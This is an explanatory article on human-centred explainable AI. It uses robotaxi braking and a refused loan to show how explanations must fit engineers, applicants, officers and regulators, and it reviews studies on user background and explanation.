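# Human-centred AI: explaining and evaluating opaque systems for the people in the loop

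## Opaque AI systems as a human-computer interaction problem

Human-centred AI is an approach to artificial intelligence that starts from the people who use a system, work beside it or are affected by its results. It draws on human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people understand and operate machines. Much of the work concerns opaque AI systems, where the person who has to act on an output cannot see why the system produced it. People still have to use, check and repair these systems, and take responsibility for what they do.

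A self-driving car that brakes for no visible reason is a simple example of an opaque system. Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox run driverless taxis in American cities, and test drivers ride in the cars during development. TechCrunch obtained injury records from the US workplace-safety agency, and SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. The known causes varied. Some Zoox cars braked for debris that was not there, and some stopped hard because the driving software had shut itself down after an internal fault. SlashGear also describes a driver who was injured when a Waymo braked for children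 who really were in its path.

To a passenger, these stops may feel exactly alike. The engineer has to tell them apart, which requires the sensor recordings, the software's list of tracked objects and the time it sent the brake command. The passenger wants to know whether there is danger outside, whether the car can safely continue and whether it will do the same at the next corner. "The car mistook a plastic bag for an obstacle and will now continue" might satisfy the passenger but would give the engineer almost nothing to work with.

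Owners of ordinary cars have experienced a milder version of this problem. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Teslas that slowed unexpectedly under cruise control. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, on the site CarComplaints, reports that drivers complained of losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead. Tesla changed the software, incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and the regulator closed the case in June 2026. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports. The regulator needed to know how often the cars slowed unexpectedly and how dangerous this was, and it could establish both without anyone explaining to drivers why their cars had done so.

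### What makes a system opaque

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company withholds its model and data to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is the user's lack of training, since reading code and statistics is a specialist skill. The third is scale. A large neural network computes each output from millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training. A single parameter seldom corresponds to anything a person would call a reason, so even the engineers who built the network cannot follow the whole computation.

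Disclosing how an AI system works ends secrecy, but does not by itself make the system understandable. If Waymo published every parameter, passengers would understand no more than before, and engineers, who already had access, would still have to work out what happened on one street at one moment. The cause might not be in the parameters at all, if a sensor was dirty or the software had shut down. Liao and Varshney (2022) make the general point in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that a fully transparent model can still overwhelm the person who looks at it. Whether an explanation works depends on what that person already knows and wants it for. In this sense, opacity is a relation between a system and a person, so the same system can be opaque to a patient and easy for an analyst to read.

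Asking how a system reached a result is also different from asking how the result relates to one's own task. *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, a short position paper by Koch and Fortes Rey that argues from examples, illustrates the difference with an online shop. An account of the mechanism would list what went into a recommendation, such as the shopper's device, the other sites visited and earlier purchases. An account of relevance would show how the product fits the current search, or how it would work with things the shopper already owns. The example shows why a correct account of the mechanism can still leave a user unsatisfied.

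### The claim about "who"

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the effort to make AI systems understandable. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) objected that the field had neglected half of its problem, because every explanation is given to somebody. They argue that the challenge of designing and evaluating an opaque system depends crucially on who the human in the loop is, meaning the person whose judgement or action is part of how the system's output takes effect. Who that person is determines what an explanation has to contain, what data researchers can and should collect, and how to phrase the reason so that the person understands it. Their example is the engineer and the rider in a self-driving car. The claim is more demanding for evaluation than for design, because if it is right, nobody can grade an explanation without naming a reader and a task.

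Ehsan and Riedl oppose the view that explainability lies in the model. On that view, a researcher opens the model up, extracts whatever drove the output, and leaves presentation to a designer at the end. Ehsan and Riedl agree that models deserve attention, but they ask whether the "ability" in "explainability" lies in the model, in the person who interprets it, or somewhere between the two. To pursue that question, they draw on critical technical practice, the habit of questioning a field's starting assumptions, and participatory design, which gives users a say in how designers build a system. They propose a research programme more than they prove a claim. Their evidence comes from one case study with the video game *Frogger*, and they leave the effect of a reader's background to further studies.

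A good argument for the algorithm-centred view is that an explanation untrue to the model helps nobody. If the car's screen reads "slowing for debris" when the software has in fact shut down, the passenger relaxes when she should get out, and the engineer searches the wrong component. Fitting the false message to its audience makes matters worse, because they will believe it more readily. Most methods for explaining an opaque model after the fact approximate it, as Liao and Varshney acknowledge, and an approximation will miss some unusual cases or even misstate what the model computes. Critics conclude that developers should choose a model simple enough to read, and in many settings with well-structured data such a model performs about as well. The criticism also applies to Ehsan and Riedl's own software, which puts a game-playing program's moves into words modelled on what human players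 said and gives up an accurate view of the program's decision process in return for speed.

Liao and Varshney answer that how much approximation is acceptable depends on the person's purpose. Someone diagnosing a fault may need the full causal chain, while someone who only wants to predict what the system will do next can use a rough rule, which takes less mental effort. They add that developers have a duty to tell people about the limits of approximate explanations. The objection still stands, and it should, because faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, rules out some explanations for every reader. Many faithful explanations remain, however, and the engineer and the passenger would choose differently among them.

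### Mental models and Norman's two gulfs

A successful explanation changes a person's mental model, the working idea of how a system behaves that she uses to predict it. Experience also shapes mental models, even without an explanation. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who report that self-driving cars often stop dangerously for harmless roadside objects. A test driver who has noticed this will brace when she sees a row of bins, and her model will protect her even if she is wrong about why the car stops.

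In *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gulfs between people and machines. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants to happen and the actions the machine makes available. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between the machine's actual state and what the person can work out about it.

A person using an image generator faces the gulf of execution when she wants to move one lamp in a picture slightly to the left. She knows what she wants but not which wording will produce it, and each attempt may alter the rest of the room.

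The braking car is an example of the gulf of evaluation. Norman divided evaluation into perceiving the machine's state, interpreting it and comparing it with one's goal. The passenger perceives the braking but cannot interpret it, and so cannot judge whether the stop was a good one. Even a crude signal can help with interpretation. Automatic emergency braking sounds and displays a warning when it activates, and the Tesla slowdowns lacked this, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*. Without learning anything about neural networks, the driver can learn from such a warning that the car has detected a hazard and is acting on it, which is a good part of what she wants to know.

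### How researchers find out what people understand

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly either, and HCI has several methods for getting at one and for testing what changes it.

In a *contextual inquiry*, a researcher watches people work where they normally do and asks about the work as they do it. With test drivers, the researcher would ride along and ask what they looked at just before they grabbed the wheel.

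In a *think-aloud study*, participants say what they are thinking while they carry out a task. This reveals misunderstandings even when they complete the task successfully.

A *Wizard of Oz prototype* looks to participants like a working system, but a hidden person produces some or all of its responses. Designers can use one to try out a spoken explanation for braking before any software can generate it.

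In a *controlled experiment*, researchers randomly assign participants to conditions that differ in a chosen way, such as whether participants see an explanation, and compare the results. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to what they varied, but the task is often short and matters little to the participants.

A *field study* follows people who use a system in their ordinary work or life, sometimes for months. It captures habits, time pressure and the influence of colleagues, but gives less certainty about what caused what.

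### High automation with high human control

An explanation is of limited use to a person who cannot act on it, so control matters as much as understanding. For decades engineers thought about control using a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1, the lowest, the computer offers no assistance. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The scale implies that more automation always means less human control.

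In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the HCI researcher Ben Shneiderman (2020) rejected the trade-off between automation and human control and drew them as two separate dimensions. A phone camera scores high on both. It sets the aperture, finds the focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture and can touch the screen to refocus if the camera has picked a bush instead of the person behind it. His example of pain relief for hospital patients puts one design in each corner of the diagram.

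| Automation | Human control | Design for pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine. |
| High | Low | A machine selects the dose from the time of day, activity and body sensors, which do not measure the pain that the patient feels. |
| Low | High | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a total limit guard against overdose. |
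| High | High | The patient squeezes the trigger, sensors and machine learning choose a suitable dose, the device gives reasons for its limits, and a hospital centre monitors hundreds of pumps. |

Shneiderman does not want every machine in the last row. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and a person learning the piano wants to play it herself. He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. He sees excessive automation in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Excessive human control, he argues, lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. The overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still presents the framework this way, with over-automation and over-control as distinct risks.

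Shneiderman's examples refute the idea that more automation must always mean less control, but they are weaker support for the hope that opaque systems can offer high levels of both. Cameras, lifts and thermostats show their state plainly, and a bad photograph is easy to retake. He puts complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier and concedes that nobody yet has objective measures of control or autonomy. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) accordingly describes his framework as programmatic and tries to supply the missing account of the process.

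Speed is one obstacle to human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, making the trader's authority meaningless. Shneiderman had also considered such crashes, and observed that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage afterwards. Control after the fact works for trades because people can reverse them, but it can't undo a physical injury such as whiplash.

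A car's position on the diagram also depends on whose control is being recorded. For self-driving cars, Shneiderman imagined regional centres that would supervise thousands of vehicles, much as air-traffic controllers supervise aircraft. Such a centre would give its staff considerable control but might give the passenger no more than before, so a single point on the diagram cannot describe the car for both of them.

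In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a more recent objection about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human input. They argue that long use of these systems wears down the skills and attention that oversight requires, and that users who face repeated approval requests stop reading what they approve. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, some of them early, but Shneiderman had already listed the loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant among his unsolved problems. If control means what a person can actually do, and not only which buttons the designer provided, then a system can start with high human control and lose it over a year of use without any change to its design.

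### Three places for a person in the loop

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent harm; to the debate over autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human feedback trains the model. For explanation and evaluation, it is more practical to ask what the person does in response to an output.

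A person may help to train the model by labelling examples or rating answers, and her judgement then affects outputs she will never see. She may make decisions with the model's advice, like a doctor who reads a risk score, and nothing happens until she acts. Or she may supervise the system, like a test driver with her hands near the wheel, and its actions go ahead unless she stops them. One person can have several of these roles at once, since a company can use the approvals and corrections that people give an agent as training data for the next model.

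This section is about people who use a system's advice to make decisions and people who supervise its actions. Both have to respond to a particular output in the time available, which may be an afternoon for a doctor but is less than a second for a test driver.

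## Who is in the loop and what each person needs to know

If a good explanation depends on its reader, designers first have to find out who the readers are and what each of them will do next. In an invented case, a nurse applies for a car loan a year after taking four months of unpaid leave to look after her father. The bank's model estimates that she is likely to default, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know why, and so does the loan officer who has to tell her. The developer who maintains the model wants to know whether it made a mistake, and a regulator wants to know whether it makes the same mistake about other people. All four are stakeholders, meaning people who build, use, supervise or audit a system, or whose lives it affects.

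### Sorting people by role

Analyses of who is in the loop usually start with a list of roles. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposed six. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it information and receive its output, and executors make decisions informed by that output. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions. Data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it.

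Tomsett and colleagues use a loan application as an example. They class the employee who deals with the customer as an operator, and the more senior staff who have already decided what the bank does with each score as executors. The distinction affects what the nurse's loan officer needs. If he can overrule the model, he needs to know when to distrust it. If he can only pass on the result, he needs an accurate reason to give her and somewhere to send a complaint.

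A role list also helps designers notice people they might forget. Earlier borrowers, whose records trained the model, never see its output, so explaining the nurse's refusal doesn't help them. They may want to know what happens if they withdraw their data, which depends on the model. For example, deleting a record has no effect on a neural network until someone retrains it. The list can also show where interests conflict. The nurse wants to know what to change, but the lender may fear that a full answer would help applicants game the model.

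Tomsett and colleagues allow one person to hold several roles, and they disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system advises on treatment. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, all but two of whom had experience of more than one role. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they relied on engineers and vendors they trusted to help them understand it. Some, like the loan officer, had to understand the system well enough to explain it to someone else. Hoffman and colleagues turned the interviews into a "playbook" for developers, which lists what each group wants from explanations, what makes explaining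 difficult and what to be careful about. Everyone interviewed had a postgraduate degree and professional experience of such systems, so the interviews are a poor guide to what the nurse would want.

Some software already groups its users by role. Hoffman and colleagues point to an IBM demonstration with separate loan screens for the bank's customer, the loan officer and the data scientist, each more complex than the last. Separate screens work well if the people within each group need roughly the same thing.

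Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, doubt that they do. One list they criticise, from Hong, Hullman and Bertini's *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), divides people into builders, breakers and consumers of models. A doctor and a patient could both be consumers, despite their very different medical knowledge. Other researchers rank people from novice to expert, often by their knowledge of machine learning. The nurse would come near the bottom of that ranking, although she is the only person in the case who knows why her pay stopped for four months.

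### What people know and what they are trying to do

Suresh and colleagues describe what a person knows separately from what she needs. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is the kind of theory found in textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is skill in applying theory with tools, learned through demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge comes from a person's life and work, and includes memories and values that are hard to write down.

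A person can have each kind of knowledge in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain and the milieu. The data domain is the subject the data describes, which here is lending. The milieu is the setting in which a person encounters the system, including the bank branch and the history of the neighbourhood.

The developer knows the mathematics of machine learning and its standard software, and has learned from practice which settings work, but may know no credit law. The loan officer knows the rules of lending, can read a credit file quickly and remembers borrowers who recovered from a bad year. The nurse has personal knowledge of the data domain because she lived through the events in her file. She also has personal knowledge of the milieu because she knows how banks have treated people in her part of town, and years of using recommendation algorithms may have given her some instrumental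 knowledge of it. A housing campaigner might have formal knowledge of the milieu from studying redlining, the past refusal of American lenders to serve certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black.

Suresh and colleagues use redlining to argue that an explanation confined to the model and its data is incomplete. A developer may correctly report that the training data contains few successful borrowers from one neighbourhood. This may be because banks refused to lend there, and a reader who does not know that could take the gap as evidence that the residents are poor credit risks.

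The other half of the framework concerns needs, and descends from long-term goals to immediate tasks. The two goals are to understand the model and to trust it, and Suresh and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach either directly. Beneath the goals are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- ensuring that it complies with standards or regulations
- working out how to act on its output
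- justifying an action that the output influenced
- finding out how a system uses one's own data
- learning about the domain
- contesting a decision.

The tasks are what a person can do to meet an objective. She can assess whether a particular prediction is reliable, look for mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour, find out what information the model uses, find out how much each factor influences the output, or learn the model's strengths and limits.

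The nurse's long-term goal is to be able to trust the bank's process, but her objective this week is to contest the refusal. To do that, she has to look for a mistake in the prediction, and she may find that the model has counted her leave as unemployment. The loan officer's objective is to decide what to do with the score. He also has to look for mistakes, but he will check the credit file, while she relies on her memory. The example also shows why Suresh and colleagues refuse to assign objectives to roles. Most researchers treat debugging as the developer's job, but here the nurse may be the one who finds the bug.

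Suresh and colleagues classified 58 papers to see how well their categories covered existing research. Every category appeared in more than one paper. Debugging or improving a model and justifying an action each came up in 21 papers, while contesting a decision came up in seven and finding out how a system uses one's data in six. Researchers had paid much more attention to what the bank's staff would want than to what the nurse would want.

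The exercise shows that the categories fit the literature, with some exceptions. For example, the framework leaves out a company's wish to persuade its users. Suresh and colleagues did not test whether a design team would produce better explanations by using the categories. They also concede that "milieu" covers so much that it may need splitting.

### From needs to questions

Designers still have to turn an objective such as contesting a decision into something they can put on a screen. One way is to collect the questions people would ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a question bank for this purpose in *Questioning the AI*. They started by reviewing the available explanation techniques and working out which questions each could answer, then borrowed question types from earlier research on other software, and arrived at nine categories.

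Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, who listed 170 questions that users of their products ask. Of these, 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside another 22 as too specific to one product. From the remaining 24 they drew five further forms of question, including ones about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what other people have experienced with it.

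*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by an overlapping team, matches each category to kinds of explanation. The table applies its guide to the loan.

| Type of question | Example from the loan | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the model rate me as high risk? | The features of this case that drove the prediction, or similar cases with the same result |
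| Why not | Why did it not rate me as low risk? | What would have to differ for the other result, or typical cases that received it |
| How to be that | What would I have to change to get the loan? | Features that would alter the result if they changed, or nearly identical cases with a different result |
| How to still be this | How far could an approved applicant's income fall before the bank refused? | Ranges or rules within which the result stays the same |
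| What if | What if I asked for a smaller loan? | The prediction for the changed input |
| How | How does the model assess applicants in general? | The main factors, a set of rules or a simplified decision tree |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, known limitations |
| Data | Whose records did it learn from? | The source, size, coverage and possible biases of the training data |
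| Output | What does the score mean, and what should the bank do with it? | The scope of the output and advice on using it |

Liao and colleagues offer the guide only as a suggestion, for systems that give people predictions or recommendations. A chatbot or an agent may raise questions the guide does not cover.

The IBM designers often ranked "why" questions at the top, and these questions came up for every product. Users tended to ask them after a surprise, so they often had another result in mind and were really asking "why not". Many explanation techniques could not answer that. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, described a method that would report that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, especially for users without a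 background in AI. However, this is the designers' view of their users, and all the designers worked for one company, before chatbots built on large language models were in wide use.

The question bank is more useful when designers also ask why users want to know. Liao and colleagues build this into a four-step process. First, designers ask users for their questions and the reasons behind them. Second, they group the questions, decide which matter most and turn the reasons into requirements. Third, they work with AI engineers to match each group to a technique. Fourth, they design the explanation, check it against the requirements and revise it.

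In 2020 a team tried the process on a model that predicts events such as unplanned hospital admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The person with the most questions asked which algorithm produced the predictions and why the team had chosen it. She told the interviewers she wanted to know when the model might miss something, so that she could rely more on her own clinical experience. She needed a short account of the model's limits, but a designer who had recorded only what she asked might have given her a diagram of a neural network.

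That participant had long experience with AI, and the team noticed that such experience affected the number and variety of questions people asked. An applicant who asks only "why?" may need to know much more. For this reason, and because some projects have little access to users, Liao and colleagues suggest using the question bank as a checklist.

### One refusal, four readers

The same method turns the loan refusal into four sets of requirements.

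| Reader | Question | Decision at hand | Test of a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do about it? | Correct the file, contest the refusal or apply again later | She can spot an error in her record, or learns of a change that really would alter the result |
| Loan officer | Can I rely on this score for this person? | Uphold the refusal, overrule it or refer it to someone senior | He catches more wrong refusals without overturning sound ones, and can give her the true reason |
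| Developer | Does the model treat other people's leave in the same way, and why? | Change the data, change the model or leave both alone | The developer can reproduce the fault and confirm that a repair removes it |
| Regulator | Does the bank follow the rules, and do wrongful refusals fall more heavily on some groups? | Investigate further, demand changes or close the case | The regulator can check the answer against records of many decisions |

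Suppose the bank tells all four readers only that the nurse would have received the loan if her income had been $3,000 higher. This may be true, and may even help her, since she is back at work and will earn more this year. But if the bank refused her because the model mistook her leave for unemployment, she will wait a year when a letter from her employer might have been enough.

The sentence describes one change that would have reversed the result, but paying off a credit card might have done so too. The loan officer could read it as a diagnosis and conclude that the nurse earns too little. The developer would start in the wrong place, by examining how the model handles income. A method that searches only for changes an applicant can make would never include the nurse's neighbourhood, so the regulator might infer that the neighbourhood played no part. Suresh and colleagues discuss a similar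 sentence given to a mortgage applicant from a redlined area. They object that it puts the onus on the applicant to change and draws attention away from possible discrimination by the lender.

Answers meant for specialists can also mislead the nurse and the loan officer. A developer's chart might show that credit history has the most influence across all applicants. The nurse would reasonably conclude that she was refused because of her own credit history, even though it was spotless. A regulator's table might show similar refusal rates for every neighbourhood. The loan officer might then trust this particular refusal, although a model that treats groups evenly on average can still be wrong about the nurse.

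Some answers do suit several readers. "The model counted four months without pay as unemployment" gives the nurse grounds to contest the decision, the officer something to check and the developer a pattern to search for. The regulator also needs to know how many other people this happened to and what the bank could have told the nurse at the time. Tomsett and colleagues argue that an auditor who asks about a past decision should receive the explanation that the system gave, or would have given, when it made the decision. A bank that retrains its model every month therefore has to keep its explanations or its old models.

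The applicant may have a legal right to reasons or to a review, depending on where she lives. This right sets a minimum for what the bank must disclose, but a disclosure can meet that minimum and still fail the test in the table.

### What users of a bird-identification app wanted

In the loan case, what each person needs to know depends largely on their position. People who use an app for pleasure have more freedom to decide what they care about. In July and August 2022, Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings (*Help Me Help the AI*, 2023). They chose participants with a wide range of backgrounds. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, eight knew the basics or had some experience of it, and five worked with it or studied it. Their knowledge of birds ranged from none to professional ornithology.

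Kim and colleagues gave participants a survey based on the question bank. For every question, most or all of them said they already had a good idea of the answer or were curious to know more. Much of that curiosity disappeared when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out. Many would read some documentation if it was easy to find, but would not go looking for it. Three of the people who worked with AI would have gone further, by contacting the developers or experimenting with the data themselves. Three others with moderate knowledge of AI were also unusually curious, apparently because they loved birds, and wanted to know how the app handles mockingbirds, which imitate other species. One participant with little AI background preferred not to know how it worked, so as not to "ruin the mystique."

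A survey that asks people what they would like to know can therefore exaggerate their needs. When the interviewers asked about using the app, differences in background mattered less, and everyone wanted information that would help them get better results. Eight participants wanted the app to show how confident it was. In the IBM interviews, by contrast, designers had dismissed confidence scores as hard to act on. A birder can act on one by taking another photo or checking a field guide, but an applicant who learns that the bank's model was 70% confident can do very little.

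Participants then saw four mock-up explanations of real identifications, two of them wrong, and described how they would use such explanations:

- Fourteen would use them to get better at identifying birds without the app.
- Seven would use them to decide when to trust an identification.
- Four would use them to take photos or recordings that the app could identify more easily.
- Three, all with a strong AI background, would use them to send better corrections to the developers.

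Users probably want to learn from Merlin because it offers expertise that most of them lack and would enjoy having. Kim and colleagues doubt that people would want to learn from a customer-service chatbot in the same way. This wish to learn also changes what counts as a good explanation. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach people something false, which they would still believe when identifying birds without the app.

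The study is good evidence of what people hope to do with explanations, but weaker evidence of what they would do. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models and drew the explanations themselves, so participants could not use one to improve a photo and try again. The groups are also far too small to establish whether a person's background changes how well an explanation works, and testing that would require experiments.

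### Starting from the user's own reasoning

Merlin's users liked explanations that pointed to particular parts of a bird, because birders identify birds that way and teach each other to do so. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) base a design process called MIND-X on this kind of resemblance between explanations and the way users already reason. They try it out on fake reviews in online shops.

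The process begins with a trained model that classifies reviews as genuine or fake, and with the users' mental model of the same task, which the researchers drew from interviews with ten people about how they judge reviews. The interviewees looked for a coherent story, plausible emotion and details that suggested real experience, and they considered what the reviewer might be trying to achieve. The researchers wrote these cues into prompts for a large language model, which explains each classification in the same terms. Designers then decide what the explanation should achieve, such as simplicity or help with a decision, and the language model adjusts the wording to suit that aim and the reader. The sixth and last step is to evaluate the explanations with people.

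Naveed and colleagues recruited 166 participants online and compared these written explanations with a common technique that highlights the words that most influenced the classification. Highlighting is poorly suited to this task because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. Participants judged the written explanations better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

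It is hard to say how much of this came from the mental models. Unlike the highlighted words, the written explanations used full sentences and drew on the interviews, and people may simply prefer sentences. A comparison with a language model that was not given the interview findings would help separate the two effects. Naveed and colleagues themselves do not regard highlighting as a like-for-like competitor. Persuasiveness is also not clearly a benefit when the classification is wrong.

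This approach can produce unfaithful explanations, because interviews reveal what people consider relevant and the model may have relied on something else. If a bank asked applicants how they think lenders judge them, they would probably mention steady work and paying bills on time. An explanation in those terms would make sense to the nurse, but if the model had relied on her postcode, she would spend her appeal defending her work record.

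## Whether a user's background changes how an explanation works

Interviews can reveal what people want from an explanation, but only an experiment can show that the same explanation works differently on different people. Ehsan and Riedl proposed such an experiment alongside their original claim. In their case study, people familiar with computing had seemed to differ from the other participants in how well they understood explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them. They suggested following up by showing engineers and lay riders of self-driving cars the same explanation and comparing their reactions.

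### Three robots that behave identically

In *The Who in XAI* (2024, first posted in 2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues ran a version of this test with robots instead of cars. They recruited 96 undergraduates from an AI course at an American university, who had already taken exams on the methods the robots used, and 83 workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Nobody was over 25, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

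Participants imagined they were trapped in a dome on another planet while robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. They watched six videos in which three robots succeeded and failed. The same program had chosen every move, so the robots moved identically and differed only in their explanations. One gave a reason for each move in everyday language. Another only announced the move, for example "I will move right." The third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

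The numbers were Q-values, though the participants did not know what they were. The program had been trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. For each action available in each situation, it stored a Q-value, an estimate of the reward it could expect to collect from then on if it took that action. The trained program always took the action with the highest Q-value, so if the values were 0.9 for left and 3.4 for right, it would go right. A reader who knew which number belonged to which move could predict the robot's next step, but could not learn why the program expected more from going right, because the program kept no record of that.

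Participants ranked the robots from first to third on five qualities, without ties, and explained each ranking in writing. The table shows each group's order, with two robots listed as equal where the statistical tests found no difference between them.

| Quality | AI students | People without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
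| Confidence that the robot can do its task | Reasons first, announcements and numbers level | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then announcements | No detectable preference |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers |
| Willingness to give the robot a second chance | Reasons first, announcements and numbers level | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |

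The two groups did not differ detectably in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons. Across all five qualities, the odds of a higher ranking for the announcing robot were about twice as high among people without AI training as among the students. For the robot with the numbers, the odds were about twice as high among the students.

The students found the announcing robot easier to understand than the one with the numbers, but thought it less intelligent. In their comments, many took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, although all three robots were following the same one. They also expected to use the numbers to find and repair faults. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," wrote one. A few students worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number. Most of the enthusiasm for the numbers came from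 students who had not worked this out, and even understanding the numbers correctly would not have let them work out why a robot had failed.

Some people without AI training were also impressed by the numbers, but for almost the opposite reason. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one said. On the whole, though, this group preferred the announcements. They liked seeing the robot do what it had just announced, and took this as evidence that it was working properly. Ehsan and colleagues had included the announcements only as a baseline with no explanatory content, and didn't expect anyone to use them as a safety check.

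The rankings support a difference between the groups, but some of the paper's conclusions are slightly stronger than the data justify. The students' most striking comments are about intelligence, but a direct comparison found no significant difference in how the groups ranked the robot with the numbers on that measure. The difference was clearer for understandability, confidence and second chances. The success of the robot that gave reasons is also hard to interpret, because it told jokes. Participants described it as friendly and funny, and some wanted it to win.

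Participants could not be randomly assigned a background in AI, and the university students may differ from the Mechanical Turk workers in other ways, such as how much technology they use. Participants only watched videos, so the study shows what they thought of the explanations and how they imagined using them, not whether either group would make better decisions with one explanation than with another.

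### When a well-meant explanation misleads

The Q-values were real, so Ehsan and colleagues had not set out to deceive anyone. A companion paper, *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021), calls this kind of result an explainability pitfall, meaning a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Users may trust a system too much, for example, or misjudge what it can do. A dark pattern, by contrast, is designed to trick people. A pitfall can become a dark pattern if, for example, a company that knows its customers trust numbers deliberately shows them manipulated ones.

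Designers often discover a pitfall only after people start using the explanation. Ehsan and Riedl conclude that good intentions do not excuse designers from looking for pitfalls. They recommend studies with varied users, training for designers and users, and explanations that prompt people to consider how the system might have acted in other circumstances.

The robot study also suggests that the same pitfall can need different remedies for different people. Ehsan and colleagues propose showing AI students cases in which the robot's numbers are wrong, so that they learn that numbers aren't necessarily right. People who are impressed by numbers they can't understand would instead see examples in which such numbers turn out to be gibberish. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

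### Personality, age and gender among lay users

If training in AI affects how people see an explanation, other characteristics might too. Designers could then tailor explanations to a user's age or personality. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) doubted that this would be worthwhile and looked for characteristics that mattered.

In one study, 149 people aged 18 to 67, recruited online, checked an AI model that flags toxic comments. For each comment, the screen showed the model's verdict and the ten words that had counted most towards or against it. One commenter complained that "bastard", a perfectly good word for centuries, was no longer acceptable. The explanation gave "bastard" a weight of 0.829 towards "toxic", while no other word had a weight above 0.03. A participant could see from this that the verdict depended mainly on the word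 itself and little on what the commenter was saying about it.

Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of the 100 comments as they could. They could correct the verdict, change the weight of a word or add words the model had missed. Afterwards they answered questions about their trust in the system, rated how well they understood it, and took a test of their actual understanding, scored out of 15. Nimmo and colleagues looked for links between these results and each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

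None of the characteristics predicted how much people engaged with the explanations, and none reliably predicted trust. Only age and openness were associated with actual understanding, both negatively. By the study's estimates, a person 30 years older would score between one and a half and two points lower on the test, and a person one point higher on the seven-point openness scale would score about half a point lower. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

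The result for openness is odd, since one would expect curious people to learn more about a new system. Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement error, because their questionnaire had only ten questions for all five traits and is known to be less reliable for openness. The result for age is easier to believe, but the test included questions about how to use the screen, so older participants may have had more trouble with the software than with the explanations.

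People's ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores. So a designer who tailored explanations until each user reported understanding them could end up with satisfied users who understood no more than before.

### Why both studies can be right

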